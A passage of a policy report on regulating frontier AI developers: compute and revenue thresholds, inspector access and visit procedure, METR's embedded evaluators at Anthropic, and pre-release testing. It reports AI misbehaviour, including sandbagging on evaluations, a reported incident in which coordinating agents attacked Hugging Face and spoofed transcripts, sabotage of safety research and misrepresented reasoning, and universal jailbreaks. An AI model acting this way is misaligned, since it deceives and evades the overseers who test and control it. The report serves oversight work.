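| California, SB 53 | Over 10^26 | Over $500 million in revenue last year for the main duties | The legislature, after yearly official advice |
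| New York, RAISE Act | Over 10^26 | Over $500 million in revenue last year for the main duties | The legislature, after yearly official advice |
| FRONTIER Act | Over 10^26 | "Large": over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. "Very large": over $5 billion and at least $10 billion | The Under Secretary, upwards only |
| Anthropic's framework | Over 10^25 | Over $500 million a year in AI revenue, or over $1 billion a year on AI research and development | Left open; an agency reviews the criteria at least yearly |

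The EU's strictest duties would therefore apply to the example model, but none of the three American texts would cover it. The framework that Anthropic (2026) proposed in June would cover it only if its developer also met one of the two financial tests.

New York's original RAISE Act had no revenue test. It covered developers that spent more than $5 million on computing for one frontier model and more than $100 million in total, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The revenue test came later. Revenue is easier to check, but it is a poor guide to danger. Safe Superintelligence, founded in 2024, raised billions of dollars before it had a product to sell. Such a developer could train a model far above 10^26 FLOP and still escape most of the duties in California and New York. The FRONTIER Act has a milder version of this gap because it covers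 only developers that meet both its revenue test and its spending test. Anthropic's proposal closes the gap by covering developers that meet either one.

### How a compute threshold goes out of date

If better methods halve the compute needed for a given capability every year, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take about 1.25 × 10^25 in three years, far below the American threshold and barely above the European one. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would allow the Under Secretary to raise its threshold but not lower it. Its drafters seem to have worried mainly about the opposite problem, that computing gets cheaper and the law gradually covers ordinary companies. Both problems are real, so a regulator needs to be able to move the threshold in either direction.

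Training compute also explains less of a model's ability than it used to. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, does better on many tasks when it has more time to reason before answering. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) notes that the smaller o1-mini beat many frontier models at coding, although it had almost certainly used less than 10^26 FLOP in training. The paper also notes that dozens of small models working together may be as dangerous as one large model, though none of them exceeds the compute threshold alone.

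Distillation, or training a small model on a larger one's outputs, makes the problem worse. The original RAISE Act expressly covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million in computing, according to a comparison on the legal site JD Supra. The amended definition in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has only the 10^26 test. A developer could keep its largest model private, sell a distilled one with many of the same abilities, and owe no transparency report for the model it sells.

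Compute is still useful because it is the only one of the three measures that a developer can work out for a particular model before building it. It works better as a reason to examine a model than as a judgement that the model is dangerous.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

In a paper published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Ball, who later joined the White House science office, and Ramakrishnan, a law professor, suggest deciding coverage by company. One example they give is to cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the past calendar year or plans to in the current one. The duties would then apply to the company's activities as a whole.

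The first argument for defining coverage by company rather than by model is that companies change more slowly. Legislators who know little about AI can tell which companies spend billions on it but would struggle to keep a technical definition current. A high spending threshold also exempts start-ups and lets the regulator's few experts concentrate on the companies that matter most.

The second argument is that some dangers don't belong to any one model. A developer might let a foreign government steal the secret of a much better training method, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. Two of its models might be harmless separately but dangerous together, such as a capable agent with no knowledge of biological weapons and a weaker model with that knowledge. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI with finance. A drug that has left the factory rarely becomes more dangerous because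 of what its maker does later, but bad management at a bank can turn a safe product into a risky one overnight. An AI developer that keeps running and updating its models is more like the bank.

They also want to avoid arguments over what counts as a "new" model when developers keep changing the ones they have. A company would instead have to report regularly on any major new capability it has found, and report any decision likely to produce one without waiting for the next regular report. Nobody would then need to decide where one model ends and the next begins.

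One objection is that a company could avoid coverage by splitting itself up and dividing its research spending among the pieces. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators have long experience of looking through such arrangements, and that with so few frontier developers an attempt would be easy to spot. This is convincing if the law defines common ownership well. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) adds together the revenue of all companies under common control, direct or indirect. The FRONTIER Act defines an affiliate by control "through an intermediary", which, read literally, leaves out a subsidiary that its parent owns directly. This is probably a drafting error, but a company's lawyers could exploit it.

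Developers could also get around a spending test without splitting, so the regulator would need accountants as well as engineers. Google and Meta do many kinds of research, and someone has to decide which salaries and data centres count as frontier AI spending. A cloud company could supply computing to a developer at a steep discount, which would lower the developer's recorded spending without either company controlling the other.

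Ball and Ramakrishnan worry more about the objection that a company test will miss dangerous models from smaller developers once the capabilities spread. They concede the point and say they have no very good answer, but they think special rules for the leading companies would still be necessary.

Their proposal also suits inspections better than release reviews. Inspectors can examine a company's security, management and research as a whole, but a release review examines a particular model, so the regulator would still have to decide which releases and updates are important enough to review. The paper allows for mixed designs, such as covering any company that has trained a model above 10^26 FLOP and then regulating everything risky that the company does. A mixed design is probably better for a regulator that both inspects companies and approves releases.

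### Measuring capability directly

In principle, the law should cover models based on how dangerous they are, regardless of what they cost to train. The June executive order comes closest to this, with its classified benchmark of hacking ability. But officials have to test a model to find out whether the law covers it. A model's abilities are also especially hard to measure during training, when some dangerous traits may first appear. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that if discovering a dangerous capability brings a company under the law, the company has a reason not to look for one.

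The regulator can get out of this circle by using compute or spending to decide who must run a standard set of screening tests, then using the results to decide which further duties apply. A developer can't avoid the tests by not knowing what its model can do, and a harmless model can be exempted from further duties early. Anthropic similarly suggests that a capability threshold may make sense later, as the compute needed for dangerous models falls.

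EU law already combines the measures in roughly this way. It presumes that a model above 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", and the provider can try to rebut this with evidence such as benchmark results. The provider has the burden of proof, can't use its safeguards as grounds for rebuttal, and remains bound by its duties while the European Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, under the procedure on its *Article 52* page.

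The weak point is the definition of high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models", because the threshold rises whenever the best models improve. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, its provider could argue that it no longer ranks among the most advanced once a competitor releases a better one, even though it is no safer than before. A fixed level of capability would be more sensible for dangers like this.

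### The two tiers for chemical sites

European chemical regulators have long based a site's duties on the quantity of hazardous substances it holds. The Seveso rules are named after the Italian town where a chemical plant released dioxin in 1976. The current directive, from 2012, sets two thresholds for each substance. A site enters the lower tier at 10 tonnes of chlorine and the upper tier at 25 tonnes. Operators in both tiers must notify the authorities and write a policy for preventing major accidents. Upper-tier operators must also submit a detailed safety report, prepare an emergency plan and inform the public nearby. Inspectors normally visit upper-tier sites every year and lower-tier sites every three years.

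An operator can't avoid coverage by holding a little of several substances. For example, 6 tonnes of chlorine and 25 tonnes of ammonia are each below their lower thresholds of 10 and 50 tonnes. But the operator has to add the fractions, 0.6 and 0.5, and the site is covered because the total is more than 1. None of the AI texts has a rule like this for a company that runs many smaller models together.

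An AI regulator could adopt the tiers with few changes. Developers in the lower tier would notify it of large training runs, publish a safety framework and report incidents. Those in the upper tier would also face inspections and release reviews. The FRONTIER Act similarly separates "large" from "very large" developers, although its upper tier is subject to outside assessment rather than approval.

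The comparison with chemicals fails on measurement. An inspector can check how much chlorine is in a tank, and a tonne of chlorine is as poisonous now as it was in 1976. The figure for training compute is the developer's own estimate, and the same amount of compute buys more capability every year. Even the chemical thresholds needed revision, and the EU tightened its rules for ammonium nitrate after an explosion of it killed about 30 people in Toulouse in 2001. An AI regulator should expect to revise its thresholds much more often, preferably without waiting for an accident.

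### When the duties should begin

| Stage | Duty in a current law or proposal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | The EU expects developers to estimate compute before a large run and notify the Commission within two weeks if it will cross the line | Nobody knows yet what the model will be able to do |
| Before internal deployment | California and New York require a framework that covers the decision to use a model "extensively" inside the company | The company makes the decision itself, and neither law defines "extensively" |
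| Before release | California, New York and the FRONTIER Act require a published report at or before release | The company may have used the model internally for months |
| After major updates | The same three texts require a new report for a substantial or material change | Someone has to decide which changes are substantial |

The most serious objection to a release rule is that it misses the risks of internal deployment. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine two developers that release nothing. One uses its model to make money on financial markets, and the other has a misaligned model that builds its own successors or monitors the company's security.

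Current laws deal with developers' internal use of models mostly through paperwork. In California and New York, large developers send officials a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from this use, by default every three months. The FRONTIER Act would require the same nationally. These summaries are useful, but companies write their own, and a lot can happen in three months. EU law has a different gap. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes that it excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market. The Commission counts the large initial training run as part of a model's life, so a developer has early duties for a model it plans to sell in Europe, but may have none for a model it never intends to sell there.

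Developers would notify the regulator and run the screening tests the first time a model clearly more capable than the last one reviewed is shared outside the team that trained it, or gains the ability to change the company's code without a person approving each step. This would be better than requiring approval for every internal version, which developers would reasonably object to because they produce new versions all the time and abandon most of them. Outright limits on using these more capable models for AI research would be a form of pacing and would need a separate justification.

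Anthropic's test for updates is the most practical. A developer would publish a new report if a model is materially more capable in a listed area of risk than any it has deployed before, or if it deploys an equally capable model with materially weaker safeguards. The test ignores version numbers, which companies choose for marketing reasons. It would also cover a company that quietly loosened its filters without changing the model.

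### Open-weight models and small developers

Publishing a model's weights should count as a separate stage, because a company can't reverse it and may do it long after it starts selling access to the model. The FRONTIER Act sensibly lists releasing weights as an example of a substantial modification. EU law exempts open-source models from some documentation duties unless they are classed as posing systemic risk.

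Once a model's weights are published, other people can modify it. Under the EU guidelines, someone who modifies a model takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than roughly a third of the original training compute, as the law firm Slaughter and May explains. For the example model, that would be 8 × 10^24 FLOP. This threshold spares the thousands of businesses that make small adjustments. But training a model to stop refusing dangerous requests takes only a tiny fraction of that compute, so the rule misses one of the changes that matter most. The regulator's only real opportunity to address this is before the original developer publishes the weights, and it should assume then that someone will remove the safeguards.

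Exempting small developers is right for now but may not stay right. New York exempts universities in the state for academic research. California's legislature wrote into SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require another law. A power like the European Commission's to designate individual models would let a regulator act without waiting for that law, but developers would need a quick way to appeal. A provider that the Commission designates must wait six months before asking for a reassessment. A large company can wait that long, but a start-up might not survive.

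Designation works only while few models need review. If dozens of small developers could build a model that helps with a biological weapon, the regulator could not review them all. Ball and Ramakrishnan think governments might then consider strict rules on who may possess or use powerful models, but they warn that such rules would threaten personal liberty and might not work unless other countries cooperated. They are more confident about spending heavily to protect critical infrastructure from attack.

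## Inspecting developers: what inspectors may see and how a visit works

Most duties that current American law places on AI developers result in a document the developer writes about itself. An inspector's job is to check whether that document is true, and how well they can do that depends on how much of the company they are allowed to see.

### Seven levels of access

An inspector can check a developer's reasoning from its published documents. In May, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a survey about how people used its model, and METR objected to the sample size and the framing of the questions. A careful reader can make such criticisms from the text but can't tell what the company left out.

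Inspectors can query the finished model to see what it does. For example, they can ask for help with a cyberattack and see whether it refuses. But they can't tell from a refusal whether the model is unable to help or only unwilling. A model may also recognise a test and deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026), written for the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, cites METR's 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's o3. METR warned at the time that its methods were not robust to sandbagging.

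Inspectors who test a version of the model without safeguards can tell whether it is unable to do a task or refusing to do it, unless it is sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). To check for sandbagging, they need access to the model's weights and its internal activity as it runs. They can then train the model a little further on a task, which may bring out an ability it did not show before, and search its internal activity for signs that it has recognised a test. They can also compute a digital fingerprint of the weights file to confirm that the company is running the same model they tested.

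Training records show how much compute a run really used, and whether the developer trained the model on the questions that evaluators later asked. They also reveal models that the public has never heard of. METR learned of three that Anthropic finished training between July and October 2026 and had not released, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

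Inspectors also have to attack the company's security and monitoring systems, with its knowledge, to learn whether it could stop a thief or catch one of its own AI agents misbehaving. METR's *Updates*, a list of the organisation's work, includes two such exercises in 2026, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI. Each took three weeks and revealed new vulnerabilities.

Interviews can reveal what nobody wrote down, such as a test that a team dropped to meet a launch date. Staff also know which records are worth requesting. Interviews need little more than a private room, while giving inspectors access to a model's weights creates another way for the weights to leak. A regulator should probably interview staff on every inspection and request the weights only when a particular question requires them.

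### A visit from start to finish

Inspectors might visit on a regular schedule, or in response to an incident or a whistleblower's complaint. A scheduled visit needs some notice so that the company can set up accounts and reserve computing capacity. An unannounced visit is more useful when inspectors suspect that somebody would hide evidence if warned. American nuclear rules allow unannounced visits. A power plant must let authorised inspectors in as readily as it lets in its own employees, and its staff may not warn others that an inspector has arrived.

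On arrival, the inspectors show a written authority that states what they may examine and why. A company that turns them away should face a penalty. The inspectors next order the company to preserve its records, because an engineer can delete a log in seconds.

An AI developer's models may tamper with records too. METR spent six days at OpenAI investigating how the company's agents came to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, some 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately sent each other over 70,000 messages on an unapproved message board. Of these, 700 joined the attack. METR judged 7% of the transcripts it examined to be spoofed. Inspectors should therefore copy logs from a system that neither the researchers nor the models can edit, and the law would have to require developers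 to keep one.

Inspectors should interview employees without managers present. METR has asked developers to allow private interviews, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. If a company lawyer sits in on every interview, the company learns who said what, and employees will be more careful about what they say.

Nobody can read everything that a frontier developer records, so inspectors take samples. If a fraction p of the records contain a fault and inspectors read n of them at random, the chance of seeing at least one faulty record is

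1 − (1 − p)^n

Inspectors who check 150 randomly chosen records have a 95% chance of catching a fault that affects 2% of all records, but only a 14% chance if it affects 0.1%. They are therefore likely to find sloppy habits this way but to miss a single hidden training run. They should also choose some records deliberately, such as those for the largest runs and for any safety test the company stopped early.

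Inspectors then write up each finding with the evidence and the rule that the company broke. The company should see a draft so that it can correct factual errors, but the report should not need its approval. Serious findings need deadlines. For example, the US Food and Drug Administration gives a drug factory a list of problems at the end of an inspection and expects a reply within 15 working days. An AI regulator might allow a few days to fix a security flaw that could let someone steal model weights, and several months to improve record-keeping. On the return visit, inspectors should repeat the test that the company failed, because a company can rewrite a procedure without changing what its engineers do.

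### What European officials may demand

Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate general-purpose models, with access through programming interfaces and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". A draft implementing regulation, which the European Commission published in March 2026, is more specific. Officials could demand the weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, a view of the system's state, and every level of access that the provider gives its own employees. They could also make the provider turn off any logging that would track the evaluation. Uuk supports this because a provider that can watch the tests could adapt the model's behaviour to them.

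The draft also gives providers some protection. In proceedings that may end in a fine, they would have at least 14 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings, in no more than 50 pages, according to the law firm CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026). The consultation closed on 9 April, and a final version may change these details.

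Uuk's response to the consultation is broadly favourable but includes several objections:

- The draft does not say clearly that officials may have a version of the model without safeguards.
- It sets no minimum length for an evaluation, although evaluators widely agree that thorough work takes time.
- The Commission would not have to publish even a summary of what it found.
- The test of outside experts' independence considers only the previous 12 months, and it omits ties such as research funding and free computing. The European Medicines Agency bars experts who have worked for the drug industry in the past three years.

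The first objection is worth addressing and easy to address. Officials with the weights could probably train the refusals away themselves with little effort, but a provider's lawyers might dispute their right to do so. Uuk is more lenient on independence than the comparison with medicines suggests. Because so few people are qualified, he would let experts come straight from developers until August 2028, but bar them from returning to the industry for a year after they finish.

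A bigger gap is that Article 92 does not let the AI Office turn up unannounced. The Commission's competition officials can arrive at a company's offices without warning, copy files and seal rooms. The AI Office must send a request giving its reasons and a deadline, so a provider always knows an evaluation is coming.

### American limits on searches

In the United States, the Fourth Amendment protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches. The Supreme Court held in *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978) that workplace safety inspectors need a warrant if the owner refuses to let them in. Such a warrant is fairly easy to get, because inspectors need no evidence of a violation if they chose the business under a neutral plan. A judge can also issue the warrant without telling the company, so the inspection can still be a surprise.

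The Court makes an exception for "closely regulated" industries, where inspectors may enter without a warrant. *New York v. Burger* (1987), a case about a yard that dismantled cars, set three conditions. The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the business, it must need to inspect without warrants, and the law must limit the time, place and scope of inspections tightly enough to substitute for a warrant. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court declined to treat hotels as closely regulated and noted that it had recognised only four such industries in 45 years.

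Frontier AI has almost no history of federal regulation, so Congress would be unwise to rely on the exception to the warrant requirement. It could instead create a fast procedure for obtaining warrants, and let inspectors demand records through an order that the company can challenge before a judge. If the regulator issued licences, consent to inspections could also be a condition of holding one.

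Trade secret law restricts what officials may publish much more than what they may see. Federal law makes it a crime for officials to disclose trade secrets without authority. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the government may owe a company compensation if it promises to keep data confidential and then discloses it. A regulator therefore needs to decide what it will publish before it promises confidentiality.

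### Inspectors who stay

Nuclear and bank regulators send inspectors on visits of a week or two, and also station some inside the firms they oversee. The NRC, the American nuclear regulator, normally has at least two resident inspectors at each power plant and moves them after seven years at most, to keep them from growing too close to the staff. On an ordinary day they visit the control room, read the operators' logs, go to the plant's planning meeting and watch some maintenance or a test. Specialists from regional offices join them for subjects that need more expertise.

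Resident inspectors can still miss a serious fault. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a hole about the size of a football in the lid of the reactor vessel. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through a cracked nozzle, and the acid had eaten through about six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining less than half an inch thick held back the coolant.

The acid had been corroding the lid for years and had left plenty of signs. Rust-coloured particles clogged the radiation monitors' filters so fast that staff had to change them every few days instead of about once a month. A photograph from 2000 showed rusty deposits running down the lid. NRC inspectors knew of some of these signs but did not recognise how serious they were or alert their superiors. The plant's owner had also given the NRC false information about how well it had inspected and cleaned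 the lid. The NRC asked plants with a high risk of cracks to check their nozzles by the end of 2001, but it let Davis-Besse keep running until February 2002.

More access would not have helped much, because the resident inspectors could already go anywhere in the plant. They needed a rule requiring them to refer any unexplained sign to a specialist. At an AI developer, such a sign might be a model that suddenly scores worse on a dangerous-capability test, or a large amount of computing that no team admits to using.

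Bank regulators use much larger teams. In 2012, the press reported that about 110 federal examiners worked inside JPMorgan Chase, roughly 70 from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and 40 from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. Examiners like these read internal risk reports, check samples of loans, question managers and write letters listing what the bank must fix. Regulators usually rotate the head of a team after about five years. Even with that many examiners at JPMorgan, regulators had stationed nobody in the office whose traders lost more than $6 billion that year, so the head of an inspection team has to keep checking which parts of the company the team never sees.

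### The embedded evaluators of 2026

Anthropic cited bank examiners as its model when it gave independent evaluators access to the company. In his September call for a slower pace, Dario Amodei also asked developers to accept embedded evaluators, who are independent but work inside a company with access close to an employee's. Anthropic immediately committed to doing so, and on 15 October it announced the first results in a post called "An update on independent evaluators".

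Anthropic has given six METR employees company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. It encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to a colleague. The evaluators do not have access to customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of Anthropic's models. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, the company worries that the architecture could leak because the evaluators may also work for its competitors, but it will generally try to share such details when the stakes are high enough.

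Publication was harder to agree on. Shortly before the announcement, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. In the end, Anthropic gave up any veto over METR's findings on its risks, incidents and practices. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic can still require redactions in narrow categories it defined in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks they were justified.

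So far only METR has these terms. Anthropic has created three tiers of evaluators. Those in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need permission to publish. Those in the middle tier will see more and can publish without permission. OpenAI has also promised embedded evaluators, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. METR's known visits to OpenAI have been shorter. It spent six days on the Hugging Face attack and three weeks testing OpenAI's monitoring.

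Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that six people cannot audit a frontier developer. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he predicts that they will spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. Six is few compared with JPMorgan's 110 examiners, but Anthropic is a far smaller company, and two resident inspectors oversee a nuclear plant with several hundred workers. A more important difference is that a bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners, whereas Anthropic chose METR and no law would stop it from ending the arrangement. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, now wants legislation to include embedded evaluators, which could remove this weakness if the law also stopped companies from choosing their evaluators.

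### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's most revealing inspection so far was a separate project with looser rules on redaction. Between 12 August and 29 October, METR investigated whether Anthropic's progress had sped up, how much of any change was due to AI, and whether anything was likely to slow that progress down.

Anthropic supplied benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute, past efficiency gains, staffing and code data, and internal surveys. METR also held about 15 interviews on topics agreed in advance. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld relevant information that it considered too sensitive, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, an account in the newsletter thezvi.

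METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is a score that combines many benchmarks, which has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed around 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI in research, but was very uncertain about this figure. The benchmarks cover tasks that are easy to check, so they may exaggerate the real improvement.

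Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model. METR's figure was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. METR also compared the public version of Anthropic's August risk report with the private one and other internal data, which nobody could have done using published documents alone. It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

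METR was also skeptical of what insiders said. In informal polls, employees with access to Anthropic's best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated this as very weak evidence because people had answered with little thought and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

The public can check much less of this than METR could. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and its redactions to a report of about 100 pages removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose that material had been redacted and whether a conclusion depended on it. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to verify. But in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development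 Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster.

McCandlish has a point, because publishing the causes of the speed-up could worsen the risk METR was measuring. That is a reason to keep the evidence from competitors, but not from a regulator that could review it in confidence. No American agency currently has a routine power to demand that evidence. The newsletter's author supports a suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic and read the full report.

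### What a volunteer can refuse

On 1 September, six weeks before it announced METR's access, Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1, a model with relaxed safeguards, for approved partners only. The Financial Times reported that the company had declined to submit the model before release to the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, but had given similar American organisations access. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* adds that the reason remained unconfirmed.

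British officials feared that the refusal was part of a wider protectionist trend among American developers. One case may not support that conclusion, since the institute had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. But the institute could do nothing about the refusal. Under a voluntary system, testers can lose access to a model with relaxed safeguards, which is where outside testing is most useful.

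Developers' ability to refuse access also affects what evaluators write about them. METR acknowledged in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that its work depends on good relationships with developers. It had offered participants in that pilot a "silent exit option", set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions, and in some cases held back an unflattering claim. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from developers, but it does accept free access and computing credits from them. It deserves recognition for disclosing all this. An inspector with a legal right of entry would have less need to soften its criticism to keep its access.

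### Inspectors as a security risk

Inspectors who know several developers' secrets are an obvious target. METR (2026) disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key that gave it access to public models in March 2026. They used about $600,000 of computing credits over three weeks before METR noticed. A researcher had put the key on a personal server whose login check failed. In May, other attackers systematically probed METR's systems, possibly in search of access to frontier models. METR found that a faulty query tool had made some sensitive model data reachable from outside, though it believes nobody took any.

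METR took reasonable care for a research group. METR (2026) had described its precautions in February: it refers to each unreleased model by an animal codename, lets only the people working on an evaluation see the model's answers, and rehearses awkward questions with new staff. The six people at Anthropic also keep their material separate, so even METR colleagues on other Anthropic projects can't see it.

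A government regulator would need all of this and more, because it would attract foreign intelligence services as well as thieves. The best protection is for inspectors to test on the developer's own machines, under accounts the company cannot monitor, and take away only results. The regulator should keep a separate team and separate files for each developer, so that one compromised inspector can't expose the whole industry. It also has to log what its staff open, and someone outside the inspection team should review those logs.

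### How much discretion to allow

In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, published by the research organisation GovAI, Wills favours letting inspectors use their judgement over having lawmakers specify exactly what to check. He proposes a law that would forbid activities such as training a model above a compute threshold unless the developer submits to supervision. Supervisors could then read internal documents, observe meetings and interview staff at every level. They would also decide how to respond, and might offer informal advice, require changes, delay a launch or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence.

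His main argument is that nobody yet knows which rules would work. Detailed rules for AI go out of date quickly, and many of the worst risks are still speculative. Supervisors can learn about the industry without restricting it much, and can step in quickly if a danger becomes real. They can also spread good safety practices from one developer to the others. A company that cooperates can hope for lighter oversight.

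Wills acknowledges that supervisors may act arbitrarily, delay useful products, or defer to companies that could offer them much higher salaries, and that developers may not know what the regulator expects of them. Experience in bank supervision suggests that deference is a particular danger. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times the average for similar banks. The Federal Reserve's review concluded that its supervisors had seen many of the problems but had not done enough to make the bank fix them.

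It makes sense to give supervisors wide discretion over what to inspect and less over how to follow up. They could choose their own questions, records and interviews, but a serious finding would come with a deadline. If the deadline was missed, the case would go automatically to a more senior official, who would have to act or explain in writing why not. American law might also require some limits on what supervisors can choose to inspect. Under *Burger*, Congress can allow inspections without warrants only if it restrains the inspectors' discretion, so supervisors with as much freedom as Wills would like would often need a judge's approval when a developer refused to let them in.

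## Testing models before release

Inspectors can check whether a developer kept its promises, but they need tests to learn what its model can do. Most proposals include tests for the same four dangers, which Anthropic lists as biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up or amplify the other three.

### What to measure, and against what

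| Danger | What testers measure | Baseline | Worrying result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | How much the model helps a beginner with laboratory work | Beginners with only the internet and textbooks | Beginners with the model succeed clearly more often |
| Cyberattack | The longest attack that the model completes alone | The time a human expert needs | The model takes over a realistic network at a price criminals could pay |
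| Loss of control | Whether the model sabotages work or deceives its operators, and how well it could hide this | Earlier models, and the same model with no sign that anyone is watching | A confirmed case of deliberate sabotage, or a clear rise in the ability to hide it |
| Automated AI research | Which research projects the model finishes alone | Experienced researchers with the same time and computing power | The model matches them on projects that last weeks |

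Written biology questions are no longer useful for ruling a model out as dangerous. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested more than 30 frontier systems, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. AISI found that they far surpassed PhD-level experts in aspects of chemistry and biology, according to MLex's *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says* (2025). But a model that answers written questions well can still be little help to someone with no laboratory experience.

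A randomised trial measures more directly whether a model would help someone do harm. Testers give beginners a harmless laboratory task that needs similar skills to a dangerous one, and let a randomly chosen half use the model. If 10 of 100 succeed without it and 25 of 100 with it, the model almost certainly helped. With groups of 20, the same rates would mean 2 successes against 5, which could easily be chance. Large trials can take months, so a regulator could run one on a current model and use quicker tests to see whether the next model is clearly more capable. It should keep the beginners without AI as the baseline, because if it compared each model only with the last one, small increases could add up to a large one without any single model failing.

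AISI estimates a model's "time horizon" for cyberattacks, which is the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task would take a human expert. In February 2026, it estimated that the horizon at 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, or grown almost sixfold a year, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). If the hardest task in a test set is 16 times as long as today's best model can manage, models improving at that rate would catch up in four doublings, or about 19 months.

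Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat this trend. By May they were completing nearly all of the longest tasks in AISI's limited test suite, although AISI capped how much text they could process on each one. AISI also tests models in simulated networks, where Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a corporate network in 6 of 10 attempts and a 7-step attack on an industrial control system in 3 of 10. AISI cautioned that these results don't show how models would perform against defended company systems.

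Tests for loss of control examine how a model tends to behave as well as what it can do. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of whether models working as coding assistants in an AI lab would sabotage safety research. In later tests, AISI found that Mythos Preview continued sabotage about twice as often as Claude Opus 4.6 and was more likely to misrepresent its reasoning. Opus 4.7 did not appear to do either. AISI tried only a limited number of scenarios, so these comparisons are tentative.

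A regulator should investigate any confirmed case of sabotage by a model, however low the rate. Comparing that rate with a human baseline wouldn't help much, because a company would dismiss an employee who sabotaged one project in a thousand, and a developer may run thousands of copies of the same model.

To assess whether a model can automate AI research, testers can start with software engineering. METR estimates that the length of software tasks that models can complete has doubled roughly every 4.2 months since late 2024. Research also involves choosing good questions and noticing when a result is wrong. To test these skills, a regulator could give the model and some experienced researchers the same open problem, a week and equal computing power, and have judges compare the results without knowing who produced them. A developer's internal records are probably better evidence than any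 such contest, as METR's study of Anthropic's accelerating progress showed.

### Testing the safeguards separately

Testers measure a model's capability by switching off its safeguards and giving it good tools and plenty of computing power. They measure the safeguards by attacking the product that customers will get. The capability test should come first because its result determines how much the safeguards matter. Weak filters do little harm if the model can't help anyone make a weapon even with them off, but if it can, the developer needs strong safeguards and good security for the weights. For an open-weight model, the regulator should rely on the capability result alone, since users can remove the safeguards.

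Testers can measure a safeguard by how long skilled attackers take to defeat it. The British government's announcement of AISI's findings, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, describes the search for a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules. The time AISI's testers needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold increase. But they still found a way around the safeguards of every system they tested.

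Safeguards that take several hours to break are an obstacle for an amateur but not for a criminal group, and they protect nobody once someone has posted the method online. Testers should therefore also measure how quickly the developer notices and blocks a successful attack. This requires testing the whole company, including the staff who read alerts at weekends.

### How much a clean result proves

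Suppose testers ask a model n times for help with something dangerous, and it never gives any. If its true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^n. The same formula applies when inspectors sample records.

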